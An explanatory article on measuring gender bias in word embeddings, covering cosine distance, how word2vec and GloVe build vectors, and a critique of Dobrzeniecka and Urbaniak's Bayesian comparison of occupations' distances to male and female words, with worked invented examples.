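# Gender bias in word embeddings: what similar distances to male and female words show

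## Word vectors, cosine distance and the word lists

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, based on which words appear near each other, and words with related meanings get similar vectors. Software for searching or sorting text can use the vectors as a rough stand-in for meaning. Because people wrote the text, the vectors may also reflect people's stereotypes. One way to check is to measure whether "nurse" is nearer to "she" than to "he", and by how much.

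In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) measured the cosine distances between 25 occupations and gendered words in three widely used embeddings. They found that a stereotyped occupation is, on average, about as far from words of the gender it is stereotypically linked to as from words of the opposite gender. Because these are averages over lists of words, a single word such as "nurse" may still be closer to one gender's words.

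Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out that closeness between "nurse" and "woman" need not be a bias, because "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man", and all three words refer to humans. Unequal distances, however, suggest bias. To illustrate a practical effect, they imagined a search for computer science doctoral students at a university where the student pages differ only in the names. If the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, a search engine that relies on it could rank John's page above Mary's.

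Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted a psychological test to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a later version of which appeared in *Science* in 2017. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to time how quickly people pair concepts, and they read a fast pairing as a sign of a mental link. Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors treated closeness between vectors as the counterpart of a fast response and used it to build a standardised score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They considered a single comparison, such as finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman", "far from conclusive", because many words have several meanings and any one pair is a noisy measurement. They therefore compared small groups of words, as later researchers have done.

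### How text becomes vectors

Google's *word2vec*, a tool from 2013, uses a corpus (a body of text) to learn vectors that help predict the other words in a sentence. It has two methods: continuous bag-of-words, which uses the surrounding words to predict the one in the middle, and skip-gram, which uses the middle word to predict the words around it.

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "the nurse checked the patient's chart". Under the bag-of-words method, the program hides "nurse", averages the vectors of the words around it and scores how well the result fits "nurse". It then adjusts the vectors so that "nurse" fits slightly better and a few random words, such as "tavern", fit slightly worse. After a very large number of these adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" are close because both words occur around "patient"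 and "hospital", whether or not they often appear in the same sentence.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, first goes through the whole corpus and records in a table how often each word occurs near each other word. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025), which trained new vectors with this method, counted words up to ten places away on either side. The program then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), plus a constant for each word, comes close to the logarithm of the count for that pair.

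Counting how often "nurse" occurs with male and with female words can mislead, because writers leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a count of those two phrases would make nursing look like a man's job. An embedding can sometimes avoid this problem because it draws on all the words that surround "nurse", "he" and "she".

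However, a fixed table has only one vector for each word, so "nurse" has the same vector whether it means a hospital nurse or the verb in "to nurse a grudge". Newer language models such as BERT and GPT compute a new vector each time a word occurs. According to Carlson and colleagues, fixed tables are still useful where data or computing power is scarce, and in work on interpretability. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used fixed tables, partly because WEAT and similar measures have attracted the most research.

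### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

The usual way to compare two word vectors is by the angle between them. For vectors A and B,

cosine similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

cosine distance(A, B) = 1 − cosine similarity(A, B)

Here A · B is the dot product, and ‖A‖ is the length of A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Similarity runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. Distance therefore runs from 0 to 2. Unrelated words should have a similarity of about 0 and a distance of about 1.

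In an invented embedding with only two numbers per word, "she" is (3, 4), "he" is (4, 3), "nurse" is (0, 5) and "hydroxide" is (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 0 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 20. Dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.80 and a distance of 0.20. For "nurse" and "he", the dot product is 0 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 15, the similarity is 0.60 and the distance is 0.40, so "nurse" is nearer to "she" than to "he" by 0.20. The dot product of "hydroxide" and "she" is −12 + 12 = 0, so their distance is exactly 1. The distance between "hydroxide" and "he" is 1.28, which is above 1 because the angle between them is wider than a right angle.

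Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the vectors, so if "nurse" were (0, 10) instead of (0, 5), every distance above would stay the same. The arithmetic is the same for a real embedding with 300 numbers per word, except that there are 300 products to add up instead of two.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that cosine distance does not behave like distance on a map, where a detour can never be shorter than the straight line. In the example, "she" and "he" have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance between them is 0.04. The distance from "nurse" to "she" is 0.20, so going from "nurse" to "he" by way of "she" gives a total of 0.24, which is less than the direct distance of 0.40. It still makes sense to ask which of two cosine distances is larger, but not to add them together.

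The names can also mislead. Google's word2vec page lists the words closest to "france" under the heading "Cosine distance", with "spain" first at 0.68. That figure is the cosine similarity, and the distance, as defined here, is about 0.32. A reader who took the heading literally would think "spain" was the word on the list farthest from "france".

The cosine distance formula doesn't define what counts as a large gap, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that distances and similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". A value of 0.6 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other values from the same embedding, so Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also measured distances to control words with no intended stereotype.

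### The three embeddings

Google News is the oldest of the three. Google ran word2vec on about 100 billion words of news text and published a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Cultural Cartography's documentation page for these vectors, *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, quotes Tomas Mikolov, first author of the word2vec papers, as saying that the method was continuous bag-of-words, with three random words for every real one. There was some confusion about this because the original paper seems to imply skip-gram. Training took about nine hours. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with these vectors.

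The GloVe embedding is harder to identify. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak link to the Stanford NLP Group's download page, which offers several sets of vectors, but they don't specify which set they used or the length of its vectors. The 2014 sets include one trained on Wikipedia and the newswire archive Gigaword (6 billion tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks), two on web pages (42 and 840 billion) and one on Twitter (27 billion). The Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors alone come in four lengths, from 50 to 300 numbers. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak can't have used the 2024 vectors that are now also on the page, because the journal accepted their article in December 2023. Carlson and colleagues admit that, even for the 2014 sets, nobody carefully documented the exact versions of the data or how the developers had prepared the data.

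Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) made the third embedding, in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They ran word2vec on about 56 million sentences from Reddit-L2, a collection of Reddit posts and comments by native and non-native speakers of English. They used only the data from the United States, so that they could draw on the many studies of social bias there. They do not state the length of the vectors. The corpus is much smaller and much less formal than the Google News text. At 20 words a sentence, which is probably an overestimate, it would have about 1.1 billion words, roughly a hundredth as many as Google News.

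### The gendered terms and the occupations

The word lists also come from Manzini and colleagues, who took their gender vocabulary from the work of Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's teams. The lists contain seven pairs of gendered terms, which are words whose meaning specifies a gender. The remaining words are stereotype attributes, whose meaning doesn't specify a gender but which are linked to one by a stereotype. All the attributes are occupations, if "homemaker" is counted as one.

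| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered terms (7 pairs) | he, his, son, father, male, boy, uncle | she, hers, daughter, mother, female, girl, aunt |
| Occupations that the stereotype links to this gender (12 and 13) | manager, executive, doctor, lawyer, programmer, scientist, soldier, supervisor, rancher, janitor, firefighter, officer | secretary, nurse, clerk, artist, homemaker, dancer, singer, librarian, maid, hairdresser, stylist, receptionist, counselor |

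The word lists have some flaws. "Maid" is almost gendered by definition. "His" and "hers" are not exact counterparts. English allows "his book" but not "hers book", so grammar alone makes the two words appear in different contexts.

The word lists also treat gender as binary. Manzini and colleagues themselves write that real-world gender is not binary, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak state that they use the lists without claiming that anyone should ignore non-binary categories. The stereotypes are American and may not carry over to other countries.

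To test for the stereotype, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak sorted pairs of words into two groups, associated and opposite. The label depends on both words in the pair. "Nurse" is on the female list, so it is an associated attribute when paired with "she" and an opposite attribute when paired with "he". "Manager" is associated when paired with "he" and opposite when paired with "she". The study's charts use "different" for "opposite". The labels come from the word lists, before anyone has measured a distance, so the words in an opposite pair are not necessarily far apart.

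Combining the 14 gendered terms with the 25 occupations gives 350 pairs. Each male term has 12 associated and 13 opposite occupations, and each female term has 13 associated and 12 opposite, which makes 175 pairs of each kind. Every occupation appears seven times in each group. If "nurse" is close to words for people of either gender because nurses are people, that closeness shortens the distances in both groups. If the embedding has learned the expected stereotype, the associated pairs should have shorter distances on average.

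## Closeness to gender words and difference between genders

The statement that "nurse" is close to "she" can mean two things. It can mean that "nurse" is close to gendered terms in general, "he" included, or that it is closer to "she" than to "he". Each needs its own measure. Let w, h and s be the vectors of some word, of "he" and of "she", all with length 1, so that the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Then

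overall closeness(w) = (w · h + w · s) / 2

gender difference(w) = w · h − w · s

A positive gender difference means that the word is closer to "he" than to "she", and a negative one means the opposite. In terms of cosine distance, the word's average distance from the two terms is 1 minus its overall closeness, and its gender difference is how much farther it is from "she" than from "he". The word's similarity to "he" is its overall closeness plus half the gender difference, and its similarity to "she" is its overall closeness minus half the gender difference.

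In the invented embedding with two numbers per word, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.60 to "he" and 0.80 to "she", so its overall closeness is 0.70 and its gender difference is −0.20. "Hydroxide" has similarities of −0.28 and 0, so its overall closeness is −0.14 and its gender difference is −0.28. "Hydroxide" is much farther from both pronouns than "nurse", but it leans more towards "she".

### Why a word can be close to both and lean to neither

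Overall closeness is half the dot product of w with h + s, and gender difference is the dot product of w with h − s. The sum and the difference of two vectors of length 1 are always perpendicular:

(h + s) · (h − s) = h · h − h · s + s · h − s · s = 1 − 1 = 0

A word vector can therefore have a large component along h + s and none along h − s, so that the word is close to both pronouns and leans toward neither. The reverse is also possible. The only constraint is that the squares of the word's cosines with the two directions can't add up to more than 1. With two numbers per word, they must add up to exactly 1, so "hydroxide", which is far from both pronouns, had to lean toward one of them. A real embedding with 300 numbers per word has 298 other independent directions, so a word can be far from both pronouns without leaning toward either.

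The algebra shows only that a word's closeness to gender words and its difference between genders can vary separately. The two could still be correlated across the words of a real embedding, for example if words about people tended to lean more toward one gender than words about chemistry do, so this has to be measured.

The result also depends on "he" and "she" having vectors of equal length. If their lengths were 5 and 4, the product above would be 25 − 16 = 9. Cosine similarity avoids the problem by dividing by the lengths, but some researchers prefer to keep them. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, compared the gender difference with a measure that keeps the lengths. Even with the same pair, "she" and "he", the two measures sometimes disagreed on which way an occupation leans. Their agreement over 320 occupations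 was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average vectors for seven male and seven female terms may also differ in length, so the right angle is only approximate for lists of words.

### The gender direction

The vector h − s points from "she" to "he", and it is the simplest estimate of the gender direction. Its length depends on how similar the two pronouns are. If c is their cosine similarity, the squared length is h · h − 2(h · s) + s · s = 2 − 2c. Since w has length 1, the formula for cosine similarity then gives

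gender difference(w) = √(2 − 2c) × cos(w, h − s)

Zhang and colleagues give c as 0.61 in the Google News embedding. This makes the square root 0.88, so a word whose cosine with the gender direction is 0.2 has a gender difference of about 0.18. If "he" and "she" were unrelated, with c at 0, the same word would have a gender difference of 0.28. The more similar the two pronouns are, the smaller the gender difference for a given cosine with the gender direction.

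A similarity of 0.61 is high for this embedding. For 100,000 random pairs of words, the average similarity was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The average distance between random pairs is therefore about 0.87, somewhat less than the 1 expected for unrelated words. A gender difference of 0.18 is also large. Zhang and colleagues computed the difference for 48,088 frequent words with each of ten gender pairs, and found an average of almost exactly zero and a standard deviation of 0.053. Most occupations have a gender difference much smaller than 0.18. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the cosine between an occupation and their gender direction, ignoring its sign, averages 0.08 over 327 occupations. If their direction were the same as the one from "she" to "he", that would be a gender difference of about 0.07.

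Their direction differs slightly. Because any one pair is noisy, they combined ten, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son", and took the single direction that best accounts for all ten difference vectors. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between these vectors, or an angle of 60 degrees, so they are far from parallel. But they have something in common, since the average cosine for differences between random words was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

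*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of where such a shared direction comes from. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. If a program fits vectors to the logarithm of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, each vector is a sum of one contribution from each attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in the gender contribution, as do "man" and "woman", so the two difference vectors are identical. The model also accounts for an earlier, surprising finding that the pattern survives when researchers remove from the corpus the word pairs that exemplify it, such as "king" and "queen".

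Subtracting a word's component along h − s removes its lean toward one gender but leaves it about as close to the pair h and s as before, because h + s and h − s are perpendicular. Hard debiasing does this kind of subtraction with its gender direction.

### Why "he" and "she" are so similar

"He" and "she" are opposite in gender but alike in nearly every other respect. Both are singular pronouns that refer to people, and either can begin a sentence such as "___ opened the door". In the attribute model, two words that agree on nine of ten equally weighted attributes have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

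Opposites generally have similar vectors. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, note that "hate" and "love" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in skip-gram vectors because both are about emotion. They add that a word has an opposite only within some category. For example, the opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents, but "daughter" in the parent-child relationship.

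Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took 1,358 pairs of strongly contrasting words, mostly opposites, from the lexical database WordNet, such as "agitation" and "calmness". For each pair they kept one word and replaced the other, once with a synonym of the kept word ("agitation" and "ferment") and once with an unrelated word of similar frequency. They then measured how similar the two words' contexts were in the British National Corpus, using a score that predates word embeddings and is not a cosine between word vectors. They also calculated the two words' pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often they occurred within five words of each other than chance would predict.

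| Pairs | Similarity of contexts, average (standard deviation) | PMI, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.064 (0.071) | 1.471 (2.255) |
| Synonyms | 0.056 (0.057) | 0.412 (1.110) |
| Random pairs | 0.036 (0.034) | 0.032 (0.236) |

Opposites had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms, and clearly more similar contexts than random pairs. All these differences were statistically significant, but scores varied so much within each group that it is hard to tell from a single pair's score which group it belongs to. The pairs were nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the result supports the explanation for "he" and "she" only by analogy.

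Newer language models show much the same pattern. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity barely separated opposites from synonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. But a simple linear classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could recognise opposites, with up to 98% accuracy in Llama. The two results are not fully comparable, because the classifier worked on short sentences containing both words, while the cosines came from the words alone. Still, they fit the geometry, since two vectors can be close together and differ in a consistent direction.

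The similarity of the two gender terms also affects the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". A program solves it by taking the vector for "computer programmer", subtracting "man", adding "woman" and finding the nearest remaining word. "Man" and "woman" have a similarity of 0.77 in the Google News embedding, so the two steps largely cancel out, and the answer tends to be a word that was already close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" is one such word, with a similarity of 0.50 to "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues point out that the same method completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", and they conclude that the homemaker analogy results from closeness and not from gender bias. They are right that the analogy is poor evidence, but "homemaker" does lean towards "she" and comes first in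 Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of the occupations that lean most that way.

### Shared contexts and co-occurrence

Opposites occur in similar contexts and also together, as in "he or she". A high cosine similarity between their vectors mostly reflects the shared contexts, as it does for "nurse" and "doctor".

Word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for every word: a word vector, and a context vector used when the word is a neighbour of another word. Naito and colleagues explain that training fits the dot product of one word's word vector and another's context vector to the co-occurrence of the two words. The usual cosine between "nurse" and "she" instead compares two word vectors, and training does not fit their dot product to any count. Two word vectors are similar when they have similar dot products with all the context vectors, which happens when the two words tend to occur near the same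 words.

Words can have very close vectors without ever appearing side by side. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019) showed this in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* by training skip-gram vectors on made-up words that never occurred together. The average cosine distance was 0.11 between words that shared neighbours and 0.79 between words with nothing in common. It was 0.0 between words that shared no neighbours but whose neighbours had neighbours in common. These data were artificial, and real text has no such clean cases.

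GloVe is a partial exception. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) mention in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* that the original GloVe program by default adds each word's context vector to its word vector. The dot product of two such sums has four terms, two of which pair one word's word vector with the other's context vector, so the cosine partly reflects direct co-occurrence.

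Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, see the reliance on shared contexts as a flaw. They call co-occurrence "first-order" and shared contexts "second-order". When they broke down the lean of "nurse" in vectors trained on Wikipedia, the context words that contributed most on the female side included "midwife", "matron" and "nursing", which are about the job at least as much as about gender. They proposed using the products of word and context vectors instead. With skip-gram, this raised the correlation between the measured lean of 40 occupations and women's share of those jobs in the United States from 0.55 to 0.66. With GloVe, the correlation for the same occupations fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although they call the improvement consistent.

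Valentini and colleagues counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia directly, and found "nurse" 3.73 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one. This is compatible with "male nurse" being a more common phrase than "female nurse", because they counted eight terms for each gender, including "she" and "he", in a window of ten words, which captures far more than those two phrases. Their count-based measure correlated with the share of women in occupations about as well as cosines did (0.69, against 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe). The choice between counts and cosines may therefore matter little in practice for measuring the gender difference, but it matters more for interpreting overall closeness. "Nurse" can be close to "he" even if the corpus doesn't contain many male nurses, because both words may simply occur around words such as "worked", "hospital" and "told".

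### Four words compared

The table shows four words with invented similarities. It uses c = 0.61, the value in the Google News embedding, so a gender difference of 0.18 corresponds to a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction.

| Word | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Overall closeness | Gender difference | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.18 | close, leans female |
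| neighbour | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | close, no lean |
| gearbox | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | far, leans male |
| hydroxide | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | far, no lean |

"Nurse" leans female by the same amount that "gearbox" leans male. But "nurse" is closer to "he", at a distance of 0.69 compared with 0.81 for "gearbox", because it is much closer to gender words overall.

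## Measured distances to stereotypes of the same and the opposite gender

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak compared each gendered term with stereotypical attributes of its own gender, stereotypical attributes of the opposite gender, and two control lists, one of words about ordinary human life and one of neutral words.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted a statistical model to the individual distances without averaging them first. Their main criticism of WEAT is that it averages first. Comparing the average distances in the four categories would be the simplest test for the stereotype, but they also wanted to know how uncertain the averages are and whether a pattern holds for each gendered term or only for some.

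### The model

The model is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data (the prior) and updates it with the data to produce a new distribution (the posterior). The model is also hierarchical, because it estimates a mean for each gendered term and the overall means at the same time.

At the lowest level, each measured distance is a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around some mean:

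distance(i) ~ Normal(μ(i), σ(i))

The mean μ(i) depends on only two things, the gendered term t and the category of the other word:

- μ(i) = a[t] if the word is an associated attribute of t
- μ(i) = d[t] if it is an opposite attribute ("different", in the study's terms)
- μ(i) = h[t] if it is a human control word
- μ(i) = n[t] if it is a neutral control word

The distance between "nurse" and "she" has the mean a[she], and the distance between "nurse" and "he" has the mean d[he]. The 14 gendered terms and four categories give 56 such means. The article does not explain how the spread σ(i) varies from one distance to another, or what prior it has.

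One level up, the 14 means within a category are themselves draws from a normal distribution. For the associated attributes,

a[t] ~ Normal(ā, σₐ)

where ā is the overall mean distance between gendered terms and their associated attributes, and σₐ is how much the terms differ from one another. The other three categories have the same structure, with overall means d̄, h̄ and n̄. Comparing ā with d̄ is the main test for the stereotype.

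This structure pulls the estimate for each term toward the overall mean, and more strongly when the term has few data. Suppose that the overall mean is 0.60, that the terms' means have a standard deviation of 0.08, and that single distances have a standard deviation of 0.12 around their term's mean. If the 13 associated attributes of "hers" have an average distance of 0.80, the model's estimate for "hers" is about 0.77. With only three attributes and the same average, it would be about 0.71. A few odd words are therefore less likely to produce an extreme result for one term.

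At the top are the priors:

ā, d̄, h̄, n̄ ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

σₐ, σ_d, σ_h, σₙ ~ Exponential(2)

The first prior is centred on 1, the distance expected for unrelated words, and is the same for all four categories, so it does not favour any difference between them. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call their priors "slightly skeptical". They say that three standard deviations on either side of 1 cover the range from −0.2 to 2.2, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 the range is 0.1 to 1.9. The error makes no practical difference. The exponential prior has a mean of 0.5, which is large for a spread between cosine distances, so it restricts the estimates very little.

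The priors can hardly explain why two categories look alike. If the data alone gave an overall mean of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03, the prior would have about 1% of the weight and would move the estimate to 0.604. Readers who object to the priors can change them and rerun the public code.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report each mean with an 89% highest posterior density interval, the narrowest range that contains 89% of the posterior probability. The choice of 89% is arbitrary. For a bell-shaped posterior, the interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for the more common 95% interval. They prefer these intervals to classical confidence intervals, which are easy to misread. They mention a study in which 120 researchers and 442 students judged six false statements about a confidence interval and, on average, accepted more than three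 as true.

To check the model, they simulated distances with it and compared these with the real ones. In their main example, the religion words in the Reddit embedding, 90% of the real distances fell within the model's 89% intervals and 55% fell within its 50% intervals. The model describes the spread of single distances quite well. But they conclude that knowing a word's category is not much help in predicting its distance, because the intervals were wide.

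### Results in the three embeddings

In Google News and GloVe, the associated and opposite attributes are about equally far from the gendered terms, and both are much nearer than the neutral words. In GloVe, however, they are no nearer than the human control words.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call Reddit "an extreme example". The mean distance is around 0.6 for both associated and opposite attributes and around 0.9 for both control lists, which correspond to similarities of about 0.4 and 0.1. The occupations are therefore close to gendered terms overall, but any average difference between the genders is small by comparison. They conclude that nothing suggests the associated and opposite distances are "much different".

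An earlier figure for the same embedding agrees with this. Manzini and colleagues calculated a mean average cosine distance (MAC) of 0.623 between the gendered terms and all the occupations, whichever gender these are linked to. But because MAC combines associated and opposite attributes, it would be about the same if their average distances were 0.50 and 0.75.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak counted how many similarities in the Reddit embedding lie within 0.377 of zero, which means distances between 0.623 and 1.377. The 0.377 cutoff is 1 minus the MAC.

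| Category | Share of distances between 0.623 and 1.377 |
|---|---|
| Associated attributes | 47% |
| Opposite attributes | 53% |
| Human control words | 87% |
| Neutral control words | 96% |

Slightly more of the opposite attributes are far away, as one would expect from the stereotype. The gap is six percentage points, or about 11 of the 175 pairs in each group. If all 350 distances were independent, the standard error would be about five points, and a gap of this size would be unremarkable. But the distances are not independent, because the same 25 occupations appear in both groups.

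Each occupation appears equally often in both groups, so the difference between the two group averages is how much nearer the 25 occupations are, on average, to terms of their own stereotyped gender. The figures of Bolukbasi and colleagues imply that an occupation in Google News is typically about 0.07 nearer to one gender's terms than to the other's. If all 25 occupations leaned that much in the stereotyped direction, the averages would differ by only 0.07. In Reddit, this would mean averages of about 0.59 and 0.66, a modest difference next to the gap of 0.3 between the occupations and the control words. The article gives the Reddit averages only as "around .6", so it does not rule out a difference of a few hundredths.

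The study also used a second gender list, from WEAT, which compares male and female terms with words about mathematics and the arts. In the Reddit embedding, there was again no sign of systematic differences between the categories. Most of these words were missing from the other two embeddings. For religion and race, the attributes associated with a group were not systematically nearer to it than the opposite ones in any of the three embeddings.

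### Results for single gendered terms

Individual terms vary a lot around the overall means. Gender is the only topic for which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found noticeable differences for single terms, in both Google News and Reddit. In Reddit, though, some terms seemed slightly nearer to the opposite attributes than to the associated ones, contrary to expectation. The article shows the terms' estimates in charts but does not discuss these cases by name. Each estimate is based on only 12 or 13 occupations per category, so many of the intervals are wide.

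A reversed result for a single term is not necessarily evidence against the stereotype, because the associated and opposite attributes being compared are different occupations. If the occupations on the female list are nearer to gendered terms in general, perhaps because text about "nurse" or "maid" mentions family members more often than text about "executive" does, they will tend to be nearer to "he" as well.

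The table gives an invented example. The occupations on the female list have an average distance of 0.58 from all gendered terms, and those on the male list have an average of 0.66. Every occupation is also 0.04 nearer to terms of its own stereotyped gender than to terms of the other.

| Gendered terms | Distance to associated attributes | Distance to opposite attributes | Which are nearer? |
|---|---|---|---|
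| Female | 0.56 | 0.68 | associated, by 0.12 |
| Male | 0.64 | 0.60 | opposite, by 0.04 |
| Average of both | 0.60 | 0.64 | associated, by 0.04 |

Every male term is nearer to the attributes stereotyped as female than to those stereotyped as male, although every occupation leans toward its stereotyped gender. For the female terms, the same imbalance makes the stereotype look three times as strong as it is. The imbalance cancels out only when the male and female terms are combined.

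Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. They calculated the average similarity of verbs and character traits to 38 words for women and 36 words for men. The 252 verbs came from earlier research that had sorted them by whether they tend to go with women ("giggle") or men ("kill") on Wikipedia. Words for women were more similar to the female verbs than to the male verbs, by 0.022. Words for men were also slightly more similar to the female verbs, by 0.008, but this difference was not statistically significant. The male verbs still leaned more toward men, relative to women, than the female verbs did, and that result was very clear.

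### Why overlapping intervals are a crude test

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judged whether two categories differ by checking whether their 89% intervals overlap, and they say they are "quite aware of this being a crude approximation". Two means very probably differ if their intervals do not overlap, but they may differ even if the intervals overlap, because the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the two separate uncertainties added together.

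Suppose that two means each have a posterior standard deviation of 0.02. Each interval then extends 0.032 to either side, so the two intervals separate only when the means are more than 0.064 apart. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

V(difference) = V(first) + V(second) − 2 × Cov(first, second)

If the estimates are independent, their covariance is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.028. The 89% interval for the difference then excludes zero when the means are at least 0.045 apart. At a gap of 0.05, for example, the interval for the difference excludes zero even though the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

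If the estimates tend to be too high or too low together, their covariance is positive and the difference is even more certain. With a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 0.02 would be enough.

The better test is easy to run with a Bayesian model, since one can subtract ā from d̄ in each posterior draw and look at the distribution of the differences. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak suggest a comparison of this kind, between associated attributes and human words, for anyone who needs a single number, but they do not report such a comparison between associated and opposite attributes.

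### The same occupation measured against both genders

Even with that calculation, the model would have a deeper problem because it has no term for the occupation. It contains a mean for "she" with associated attributes and a mean for "he" with opposite attributes, but no term to record that "nurse" contributes a distance to each. This problem follows from the published formulas and is not one of the study's findings.

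The cost is easy to see with three occupations from the female list and invented distances.

| Occupation | Distance to "she" (associated) | Distance to "he" (opposite) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| receptionist | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| librarian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Every word is nearer to "she" by the same amount, 0.08. But an analysis that treats the two columns as separate groups compares two sets of three numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard 89% intervals for the averages run from 0.43 to 0.81 and from 0.51 to 0.89, so they overlap for most of their length. The interval for the difference between two independent groups runs from −0.12 to 0.28. It includes zero, so an analyst would have to call the result inconclusive.

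A paired analysis instead uses the three identical differences in the last column. Real differences would never be identical, but the interval stays narrow if they vary a little. Differences of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, for example, would give a paired 89% interval of about 0.05 to 0.11. The large differences between "nurse" and "librarian" don't widen this interval, because they affect both distances equally.

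The published model would give exactly the same result if someone shuffled the second column, because it uses only each column's average and spread. Suppose "nurse" were 0.82 from "he" and "librarian" 0.58, with everything else unchanged. "Librarian" would then be nearer to "he" than to "she" by 0.16, against the stereotype, and "nurse" would be nearer to "she" by 0.32. The model therefore can't distinguish an embedding in which every occupation is slightly nearer to the word for its stereotyped gender from one in which some occupations are nearer to the opposite word.

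The check with simulated distances would not reveal the problem either. It tests whether the model predicts the right spread of single distances, and the model can do this by treating the differences between occupations as random noise. Finding the problem would require checking whether occupations unusually close to "she" are also unusually close to "he".

One remedy is to give each occupation o its own adjustment:

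μ(i) = (mean for the term and category) + w[o]

w[o] ~ Normal(0, σ_w)

In the example, w would be −0.12 for "nurse", 0 for "receptionist" and 0.12 for "librarian". Subtracting these values leaves three distances of 0.62 to "she" and three of 0.70 to "he". The model would still use every individual distance, so this does not bring back the averaging that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to in WEAT.

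The gendered terms raise the same issue. A term such as "hers", which occurs in unusual grammatical contexts, may be far from all occupations, both associated and opposite. The published model draws a[hers] and d[hers] independently, so such a term makes both overall means more uncertain, although it provides little information about the difference between them.

The missing term for occupations can also make the model understate uncertainty. Anything peculiar to "nurse" affects all seven distances between "nurse" and female terms, so they are not independent evidence about stereotyped occupations. The interval around ā is therefore probably too narrow to describe such occupations in general, even though the model may overstate the uncertainty in comparing ā with d̄. The net effect of these errors depends on the real distances.

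### What pairing changes in real data

Bailey and colleagues' results show how much pairing can matter. They used two lists of traits as well as the verbs. A positive number in the table means that a gender's terms are more similar to words stereotypically linked to that gender than to words linked to the other. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Words compared | Female terms | Male terms | Both together |
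|---|---|---|---|
| 145 traits, sorted by three raters each | 0.016 (0.007) | 0.003 (0.007) | 0.018 (0.004) |
| 178 traits from research on stereotypes | 0.014 (0.007) | 0.002 (0.007) | 0.016 (0.004) |
| 252 verbs | 0.022 (0.005) | −0.008 (0.005) | 0.014 (0.002) |

The first two columns of results compare different words, such as "compassionate" and "brave", so these comparisons are unpaired. The last column is the sum of the first two, apart from rounding. It is also the amount by which the gender difference of a typical male-stereotyped word exceeds that of a typical female-stereotyped word. Bailey and colleagues could estimate this amount from paired measurements because they had measured every word against both genders.

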